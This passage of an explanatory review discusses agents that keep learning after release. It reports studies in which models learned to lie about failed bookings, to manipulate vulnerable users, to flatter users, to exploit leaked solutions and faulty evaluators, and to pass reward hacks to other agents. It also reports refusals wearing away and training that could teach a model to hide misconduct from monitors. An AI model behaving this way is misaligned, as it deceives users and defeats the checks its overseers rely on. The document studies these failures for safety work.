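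Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. It scored 59.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2 for plain imitation, and 28.1 percent on an internal software benchmark, compared with 14.8. Since all three methods used the same sessions, the difference came from the labels and how the training used them. The code-repair benchmarks judge whether code works, so the model couldn't have raised its scores on them by pleasing the engineers. The results are good evidence that users' complaints contain information about correctness, but they don't establish that users would be happier with the new model.

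The second method did worse than plain imitation when it ignored rejected work completely, averaging 37.2 percent on three code-repair benchmarks compared with 41.8 percent. Reducing the weight of rejected work by a fifth raised the score to 44.4 percent, but halving the weight lowered it to 35.1 percent. A rejected attempt may contain dozens of sensible steps and one bad one, and a single negative reply doesn't show which step was bad.

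The labelling model classified 98.9 percent of users' judgements as reasonable, but it relied on the written record, so it would have missed many of the faults that the user missed. A neutral reply is especially ambiguous, because an engineer may move on to the next task either when content with the work or after overlooking a bug. These users were also professionals working on their own code, which made them unusually well placed to judge.

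### Rewards for pleasing people

Feedback is less reliable when users can't see what the agent did, or when they like an answer that is bad for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated both situations in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users.

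In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a poor rating if the model admitted the problem, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. The ratings reflected the conversation accurately enough, but not whether the ticket had been booked.

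In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use, and some rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A calculation with invented ratings shows why training favours this behaviour.

| Policy | Average rating from the 98% | Average rating from the 2% | Overall |
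|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice to everyone | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.790 |
| Encouragement to everyone | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.214 |
| Encouragement only to the 2% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

Targeting the vulnerable users scores best, but it raises the overall average by only 0.012. A developer watching that average would see a slight improvement and no sign of harm.

The remedies were unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's results on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with people regardless of the truth).

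These results show what such training can cause, but not how often this happens in products. The model is now old, and the vulnerable users' descriptions contained hints that they were gullible or overdependent. The booking case depends less on users being vulnerable, because nobody can penalise a failure they can't see. The Qwen Team got good results with a related training method, but it trained on a fixed set of past sessions. Williams and colleagues collected new ratings after every round, so later rounds could reinforce the lies that had earned good ratings.

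Five months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

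A weighted average can behave in just this way. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of $v$ in the total, the frank answer leads by

$$0.3(1-v)-0.4v=0.3-0.7v.$$

Raising $v$ from 0 to 0.25 leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.125. A second change of the same size puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, so testing each change on its own would reveal nothing wrong.

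Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and a small group of users liked it in a live trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. The live trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared a weakness with the reward it was supposed to check.

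OpenAI monitored the full release for two days, including user feedback, then changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. This partly supports Cursor's claim about unforgiving users, because although the worse model got better ratings in a small trial, wider use helped OpenAI recognise the fault within days. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

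### A habit that spread beyond its reward

A reward can also change behaviour in places where it was never applied. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward the company used to train "Nerdy", an optional playful personality in ChatGPT. The reward did not come from users' ratings. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI examined, it favoured answers with creature words over other answers to the same problems.

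The Nerdy setting produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response without the setting. The remaining third of the mentions appeared in responses to users who had not chosen the setting. During training, the habit of mentioning goblins grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Some of the model's answers then became examples for later training, which reinforced the habit.

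User feedback helped here, but slowly. Users complained in November 2025 that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain it. A safety researcher happened to suggest checking for goblins. Mentions of them had risen by 175 percent since the launch of GPT-5.1, though this didn't seem alarming. OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4, when the habit had become much more obvious. It then removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the same habit.

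Stray mentions of goblins are harmless, and they were easy to count once someone thought to do so. The same process could spread a habit that engineers have no obvious term to search for, such as sounding slightly too confident, and users might never complain about it.

### Feedback on longer tasks

The tasks people give to coding agents are getting longer. In CursorBench, a set of tests that Cursor draws from its own engineers' work, the median task had more than doubled in size by the third version. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. CursorBench's instructions are also much shorter than those in the public benchmarks, so the agent has to infer more of what the user wants.

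Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. They think this less frequent feedback will be clearer, because the user will judge a complete result. It should also be closer to the true objective. An agent rewarded for each accepted edit can do well with ten edits that look sensible but don't work together, a problem the user will notice when trying the finished program.

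A single verdict is harder to learn from, however, because one mistaken tool call among several hundred barely affects it. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint, such as a list of the available tools, into the record at the point where the model had gone wrong. It then trained the model to respond without the hint as it would have with it. This works when the developers can recognise the mistake and know what the model should have done, but it doesn't help with a decision that looked reasonable at the time and caused trouble weeks later.

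Very late results also conflict with frequent updates. If a developer released a new version every five hours, about 430 versions would pass before the first result of a three-month billing job arrived. That result would be about a version replaced long ago, while Cursor's method depends on feedback about the current version or one very close to it. The developer could update less often, or reward an early prediction of the final result. Silver and Sutton favour agents with a learned model that predicts the consequences of their actions, but the developer would still have to wait three months to check a prediction against the job's actual result.

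In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that users tire of or come to regret, but it does less for harm that they never connect with the agent. A traveller with a fictitious booking will find out at the airport, but a customer overcharged a few cents by the billing service may never notice, and a backup that can't be restored causes no complaints until someone needs it.

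Rewarding the agent for the airline's confirmation instead of the user's thanks would remove its incentive to lie about a booking. Silver and Sutton recommend grounded signals of this kind, and this one works because the airline's record contains information the user can't see. For the billing service, the equivalent checks would be restoring a backup as a drill and recalculating a random sample of invoices, but someone still has to think of them before the harm occurs.

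## Studies of agents whose behaviour changes after release

An agent that learns from real outcomes gradually comes to behave differently from the version its developers tested. Some researchers accept this because a frozen agent falls behind as the world changes. Others argue that developers can't vouch for a changing agent by testing it once. Experiments partly support both views, and which one applies depends largely on whether the agent's reward is specified correctly.

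### The case for never-ending learning

Behdin and colleagues argue that a deployed agent should keep learning if it still receives a reward after release and can't reach the best possible policy with its limited memory, computing power and experience. A checkers program that already plays perfectly would not improve with more games, but most real settings are too large and changeable for perfection. Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change. First, the agent's own actions change its surroundings. If a billing agent waives the late fee whenever someone complains, more customers will complain. Second, the surroundings change for outside reasons, such as a new tax rate. Third, the company's goals may shift, for example from prompt payment to keeping customers. Fourth, the agent encounters situations that were not in its training, such as a new kind of fraud.

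If nobody updates the reward when the company's goals change, an agent that keeps learning gets better at a task the company no longer wants done.

The Rusting Pendulum experiment illustrates how an agent's performance can decline if it stops learning while its environment changes. The agent applies torque to a hinged rod, trying to swing it upright and hold it there, as rust increases friction in the joint. One agent kept learning throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. The researchers saved a copy of its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. Without rust, the copies did as well as the learner once it had mastered the task. With rust, they applied too little torque and their performance declined, while the learner's stayed close to the best possible. The pattern held across 30 runs, although Behdin and colleagues note that tuning the learning rate might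 narrow the gap.

The reward at each step was

$$r=-(\theta^2+0.1\,\dot\theta^2+0.001A^2),$$

where $\theta$ is the rod's angle from upright, $\dot\theta$ is its speed of rotation and $A$ is the torque. The joint rusts in this experiment, but the reward stays accurate. Suppose instead that the instrument used to compute the reward slipped by ten degrees, while the agent's own view of the rod stayed correct. A frozen policy would keep the rod upright. The learner would come to hold it about ten degrees off, and its recorded reward would look excellent.

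The ride-hailing company Lyft had a more dependable reward than most. According to Behdin and colleagues, its 2021 system was the first documented one to match riders with drivers using reinforcement learning that continued during use. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches that are possible next. Demand also varies with the hour, the season and events such as concerts. Lyft's developers credited the system with millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in additional revenue a year, as well as better pickup times.

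Lyft's task was also unusually safe for an agent to learn after deployment. The company can quickly and clearly tell whether a ride took place, and the agent could only choose which driver to send. A billing agent with access to the company's computers can do far more, including actions that affect its own score.

Language-model agents can benefit from continued learning as well. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested agents on chains of actions in a web application, where each action starts from the state the previous one left. Learning from earlier attempts raised success at every chain length, whether the agent read records of those attempts or the researchers trained its weights on them. A small model, Qwen-8B, completed none of the longer chains before training. Afterwards it completed 40 percent at length three and 6.7 percent at length ten. But it learned from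 a teacher model's attempts, so the result doesn't show that it could have learned as much from its own.

Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to cases where a reward signal "exists and can be trusted", and give click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions as examples of reliable feedback. On larger tasks, all of these are proxies. Cursor's agent Composer learned to avoid difficult edits because of how users responded, and users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The case for constant learning is therefore strongest where success is easy to measure and weaker for long jobs with many requirements, even though conditions are most likely to change during those jobs.

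They also reject the view that a frozen agent is safer, because it either degrades as conditions change or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. This is a fair objection, but people are more likely to notice a frozen agent's decline. Its score usually drops as it falls behind, while a learning agent's score rises when it exploits a faulty reward.

Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) would abandon the separate test phase. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, they write that "all the past experience is training, and all future experience is testing". They propose judging an agent by its deviation regret, which is roughly how much better it could have done by acting differently in the situations it actually met. This measure suits environments that cannot be reset, but it still adds up rewards, so any fault in the rewards also affects the measure.

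### Testing a trajectory instead of a snapshot

Pacchiardi and colleagues start from the opposite worry. Because a test at release covers only a learning system's starting point, they want evaluators to study its trajectory, the way its behaviour changes with experience. They describe five ways in which the trajectory can go wrong:

- Refusals and other safeguards wear away.
- A change in one habit alters an unrelated one, as when a reward for playfulness spread mentions of goblins.
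- The system becomes a specialist in one field and gets worse at others.
- Progress at one task brings an ability nobody intended. For example, a coding assistant that helps a security researcher may become fluent in methods of attack.
- Abilities decline over a long series of interactions.

Ordinary use can cause any of these. An attacker can also steer a system towards them, for instance through a series of requests that each seem harmless.

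Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it ideal to test a system after every update, but impractical when the system learns separately for each user. They propose running many copies through long simulated deployments in a sandbox. The copies would work on scripted tasks, serve simulated users who react to their actions, or choose their own next tasks. At intervals, evaluators would switch learning off and test each copy's abilities and behaviour. The records could then be used to train a monitor that predicts a system's later behaviour from its present state and expected tasks.

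Forecasts of an agent's behaviour may fail if small differences grow quickly, as they do in the weather. If the difference between two copies of an agent doubled every session, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only ten sessions. Sandbox tests can also miss rare trajectories. If one user history in a thousand leads to a harmful habit, a test of 100 simulated histories has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. In a product with a million users, about a thousand copies would develop that habit.

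Developers can make these problems less likely by designing systems that are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest update rules that make slightly different copies more alike over time, limits on how much experience a system accumulates, and circuit-breakers that pause or undo learning when it becomes unpredictable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has built a related system that automatically pauses its models' activity if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. Such a pause stops harmful activity but doesn't remove what the model has learned.

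Trajectory tests also have gaps in coverage, because someone must decide how the simulated users react and what to test at each interval. If the simulated customers never notice small overcharges, an agent that learns to overcharge them will appear to be improving.

### Lost skills, altered conduct and bad rewards

Studies of agents whose behaviour changes after release often treat three problems as one, although each needs a different remedy. The billing service could have all three at once.

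| | Loss of old skills | Drift in conduct | Faithful learning of a bad reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The agent gets worse at work it used to do | The agent can still do the work but takes fewer precautions | The agent gets better at earning a reward that leaves something out |
| Example | After months of domestic invoices, it mishandles foreign ones | It stops confirming a customer's identity before changing bank details | It gives refunds freely because refunds bring good ratings |
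| Effect on the reward | Falls when the old work returns | Often none | Rises |
| Remedy | Retest and retrain on old tasks | Test conduct directly, and restore an earlier version if necessary | Correct the reward |

Restoring an earlier version is a poor remedy for a bad reward, because the restored agent will probably learn the same lesson again.

### Sessions without resets

An agent's skills and conduct can change simply because it keeps working. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini et al., 2026) ran existing tests of phone assistants and software repair in two ways: with a fresh start for each task, and with up to 40 tasks in a row while the agent kept its conversation history and files. The tasks and grading stayed the same, so the researchers could compare results on the same task with and without the earlier work.

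On average across three sets of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within 1.7 points of its fresh-start score and GPT-5.4 within 0.3, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. Reliability fell more widely, with the share of tasks that a model solved on every run dropping in eight of nine comparisons. On software repair, GPT-5.4's average fell by 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

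An average can hide such a change. If a model always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, it averages 50 percent and solves 50 percent of the tasks on all three of three attempts. If it solves every task half the time, it still averages 50 percent but solves only 12.5 percent of the tasks on all three attempts. The difference would matter to a company that needs the same invoice handled correctly every month.

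All three models also worked less thoroughly, producing 20 to 60 percent less output per task and, on software repair, inspecting 24 to 32 percent fewer files. This was not a problem for Opus and GPT-5.4, apparently because they retained information about the code from earlier tasks. But DeepSeek made broad edits early and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times when each task started afresh.

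Agents kept using some shortcuts after the tasks they suited had ended. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking for more contacts. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2 percent of the time with fixed-limit scripts and 86.7 percent with scripts that confirmed they had retrieved everything. The agents chose which kind to write, so the difference may be partly due to the tasks in which they wrote each kind.

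When Froger and colleagues let the three agents keep up to a million tokens of history instead of 200,000, all three did worse on software repair, and DeepSeek fell 15.1 points below its fresh-start score. Training on long histories worked better. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on sequences of assistant tasks that followed a long earlier session, and based part of each task's reward on the results of later tasks. Working without resets had lowered the model's software repair score by 20.2 points. After training, the drop was 6.0 points, even though the training included no software repair. Most of the improvement came from practice with a long history, since training on single tasks after such a history reduced the drop to 6.3 points.

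In a pilot run that the researchers excluded, a configuration error let the agents access the reference solutions to the repair tasks. Agents working without resets found the solutions during the early tasks and reached a 100 percent solve rate by the third. Agents that were reset never used this exploit, because each reset erased what they had discovered. A developer who tested one task at a time could miss such a shortcut, and one who saw only the scores might mistake it for rapid learning.

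*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) deliberately produced the same effect. Researchers hid the solution to the word game Wordle where an agent could find it, and had five models play ten games in a row with memory. Three of the models used the hidden solution, often only after several games, and a model that had used it once almost always did so again. The other two never used it.

### Agents that rewrite their memory and tools

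In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a service agent learning from customer ratings, a natural reward for such an agent. The agent stored its conversations with their ratings, and the researchers tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its conduct stayed stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

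The agent's memory worked as intended, and the agent correctly learned that refunds please customers. The ratings did not account for what refunds cost the company, so a better memory would probably have strengthened its habit of giving them.

For a more controlled test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories with similar traps in sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8 percent of cases, but they never did so without the histories. Telling them to treat memories as reference material and decide independently reduced the rate to 51.4 percent. These figures measure how readily a model follows a misleading record, but not how often ordinary use would create one.

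An agent's behaviour can also change when no reward favours the change. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised useful strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repair. With those summaries in its context, and no change to its weights, it refused only 54.4 percent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 percent, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The baseline was an empty memory, so any long text about finishing coding tasks might have caused part of the drop in refusals. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material raised refusals to only 66.9 percent.

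Selecting for performance can have the same effect. Shao and colleagues used a program to improve the workflow of a group of coding agents over 20 rounds, and refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The best workflow generated three answers and chose one, which seemed harmless, but the choosing step favoured detailed answers, and a detailed answer to a harmful request can do more harm.

Agents can also behave unsafely when they reuse tools they wrote themselves. Agents built on eight models attempted 25 pairs of tasks designed to expose security weaknesses. In 65.5 percent of cases, the agent created a tool in the first task and behaved unsafely in the second. In almost half of these unsafe cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Inspecting each tool when the agent saves it would therefore miss many failures. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studies this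 problem for saved skills by examining whether they are unsafe on a later task.

The models in Shao and colleagues' tests are now more than a year old, but researchers still find reasons to expect similar problems. According to *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent can overgeneralise from a completely accurate record of harmless interactions. Correcting false memories would not prevent this. It is also hard to work out which memories contributed to a success. *RoMeRL* (2026) points out that an agent that tries more of its memories gets feedback on more of them, but also credits more of them with results they didn't cause.

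Better tests would have to separate the effects of an agent's own revisions from everything else that affects its behaviour. *SEABench* (2026) attempts this for agents that revise their memory, skills and controller files over long periods. It criticises earlier work for relying on existing benchmarks that do not account for gradual change.

### Shortcuts that spread between agents

Agents that work together read each other's code, notes and plans, so one agent's habit can spread to others without further training. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open models against an evaluator with known loopholes until the models exploited it, then gave programs from these models to 14 other models as examples. The researchers counted a program as a hack only if it contained a known exploit,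 passed the faulty evaluator and failed a stricter one.

With ten examples from the more influential source, the first-attempt hacking rate was 84.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 17.4 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4 percent for GPT-5.5. But when GPT-5.5 failed and could then read the test errors and try again, it hacked about a quarter of the time.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a hack spreads along a chain in which each agent learns from the previous agent's passing programs. Suppose each agent sees $k$ examples. Let $\theta_1$ be the chance that it adopts the hack when exactly one example contains it, and let $u_0$ be the chance that it passes when none do. If a small share $x$ of the examples are hacks, an agent sees one with a probability of about $kx$ and copies it with probability $\theta_1$. Dividing by the rate of ordinary passes gives the share of hacks among the programs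 it passes on, which is about $\mathcal R x$, with

$$\mathcal R=\frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

The hack spreads if $\mathcal R$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples, a 10 percent chance of copying and a 40 percent chance of an ordinary pass, $\mathcal R$ is 1.25. On easier tasks, where the chance of an ordinary pass is 80 percent, it is 0.63. This fits the experimental results. On the full set of tasks, genuine solutions generally diluted the hacks. On hard tasks, several chains kept hacking after the original source had left, and in one the hacks became more common and came with more persuasive justifications.

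Code review can reverse the spread. If a reviewer in the hard-task example blocked half of the hacks and wrongly rejected a fifth of the genuine solutions, $\mathcal R$ would fall to 0.78. In Hu and colleagues' tests, every reviewing model reduced the number of hacks delivered, but even the best rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they could see that a program had passed the faulty evaluator. Hu and colleagues produced the original hackers on purpose, so the study explains how a hack could spread once it exists but not how often such spread would begin in ordinary use.

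### Release gates

A release gate is the set of checks that an updated version must pass before users receive it. Regression tests find lost skills by repeating tasks that earlier versions could do. A comparison on live traffic then gives some users the new version and the rest the old one. Lyft couldn't divide its users this way, because sending a driver to one rider changes which drivers are available to everyone else, so it used switchback experiments, in which the service alternates between the two versions.

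If the new version misbehaves, a fallback version can take over, and a rollback restores an earlier state. Behdin and colleagues recommend live comparisons, constant monitoring and fallback policies as checks on agents' learning. For an agent with a memory, a rollback must also cover its notes, scripts and saved skills. Restoring old weights won't remove a bad habit that the agent has written into a file, and no rollback can recover refunds the agent has already paid.

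Live comparisons are poor at finding rare faults. A fault that affects one session in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 10,000 trial sessions. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 30,000 sessions, and someone still has to recognise the few bad ones. A five-hour trial also cannot reveal a fault that takes a month to appear.

Even thorough testing of a fixed version can miss serious problems. After investigating serious misbehaviour by its models during security exercises in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company has since added tests for the specific behaviour but thinks other gaps in its testing are likely. Developers of a system that keeps learning face the same difficulty with each update.

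### The limits of frequent releases

Suppose one release in a hundred has a serious fault and the gate catches nine out of ten of these. Each release then has a 0.1 percent chance of passing the gate with a serious fault. If releases are independent, the chance of missing at least one serious fault in $n$ releases is $1-0.999^n$.

| Frequency | Releases a year | Chance of missing at least one serious fault |
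|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 12 | 1.2% |
| Weekly | 52 | 5% |
| Daily | 365 | 31% |
| Every five hours | About 1,750 | 83% |

Composer's update cycle takes about five hours. At that rate, keeping the yearly chance of a serious fault getting past the gate to 5 percent would require the gate to miss one in no more than about one release in 34,000.

The table somewhat exaggerates the danger of frequent releases. A version with five hours of learning usually differs less from its predecessor than one with a month of learning, so it is less likely to have a new fault. Developers can also replace a bad version within hours once they notice it. However, frequent releases would be as safe as rare ones only if the risk per release fell in proportion to the time between releases.

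A gate that compares each version only with the previous one can also miss small changes. If every release lost 0.02 percentage points on some test, hardly any comparison would detect it, but the total loss after 1,750 releases would be 35 points. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would reveal the decline.

Constant use of the gate also leads developers to optimise for passing it. Suppose a faulty version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If developers adjust it 20 times without fixing the fault, and each version has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one passes is 64 percent. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers keep the changes that pass. Keeping some tests secret and replacing them often slows the process, but developers still learn something about the test from each rejection.

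A check can also become part of the reward by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed about 8 percent of a Claude model's written reasoning to the reward function. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. Like Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning, such an error could teach a model to hide misconduct from monitors instead of avoiding it.

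### Legal limits on change

The EU's AI Act sets out which changes to a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, require a new assessment. Under Article 43, the provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it in the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

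The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats medical devices in a similar way. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes its intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their possible risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Congress gave the agency explicit authority over such plans in 2022, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance for devices that use AI. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a proposal for closer supervision of devices that learn, with monitoring after approval and standardised tests while they are learning.

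Neither scheme would normally apply to a billing service. Both work best when a developer can describe the changes beforehand, as with a program that reads X-rays and periodically retrains on new images. The developer of a general agent that writes its own notes and tools can't list what the agent will learn from each customer. The developer could still specify in advance which parts of the agent may change, which tests every version must pass, and what results would stop the learning.
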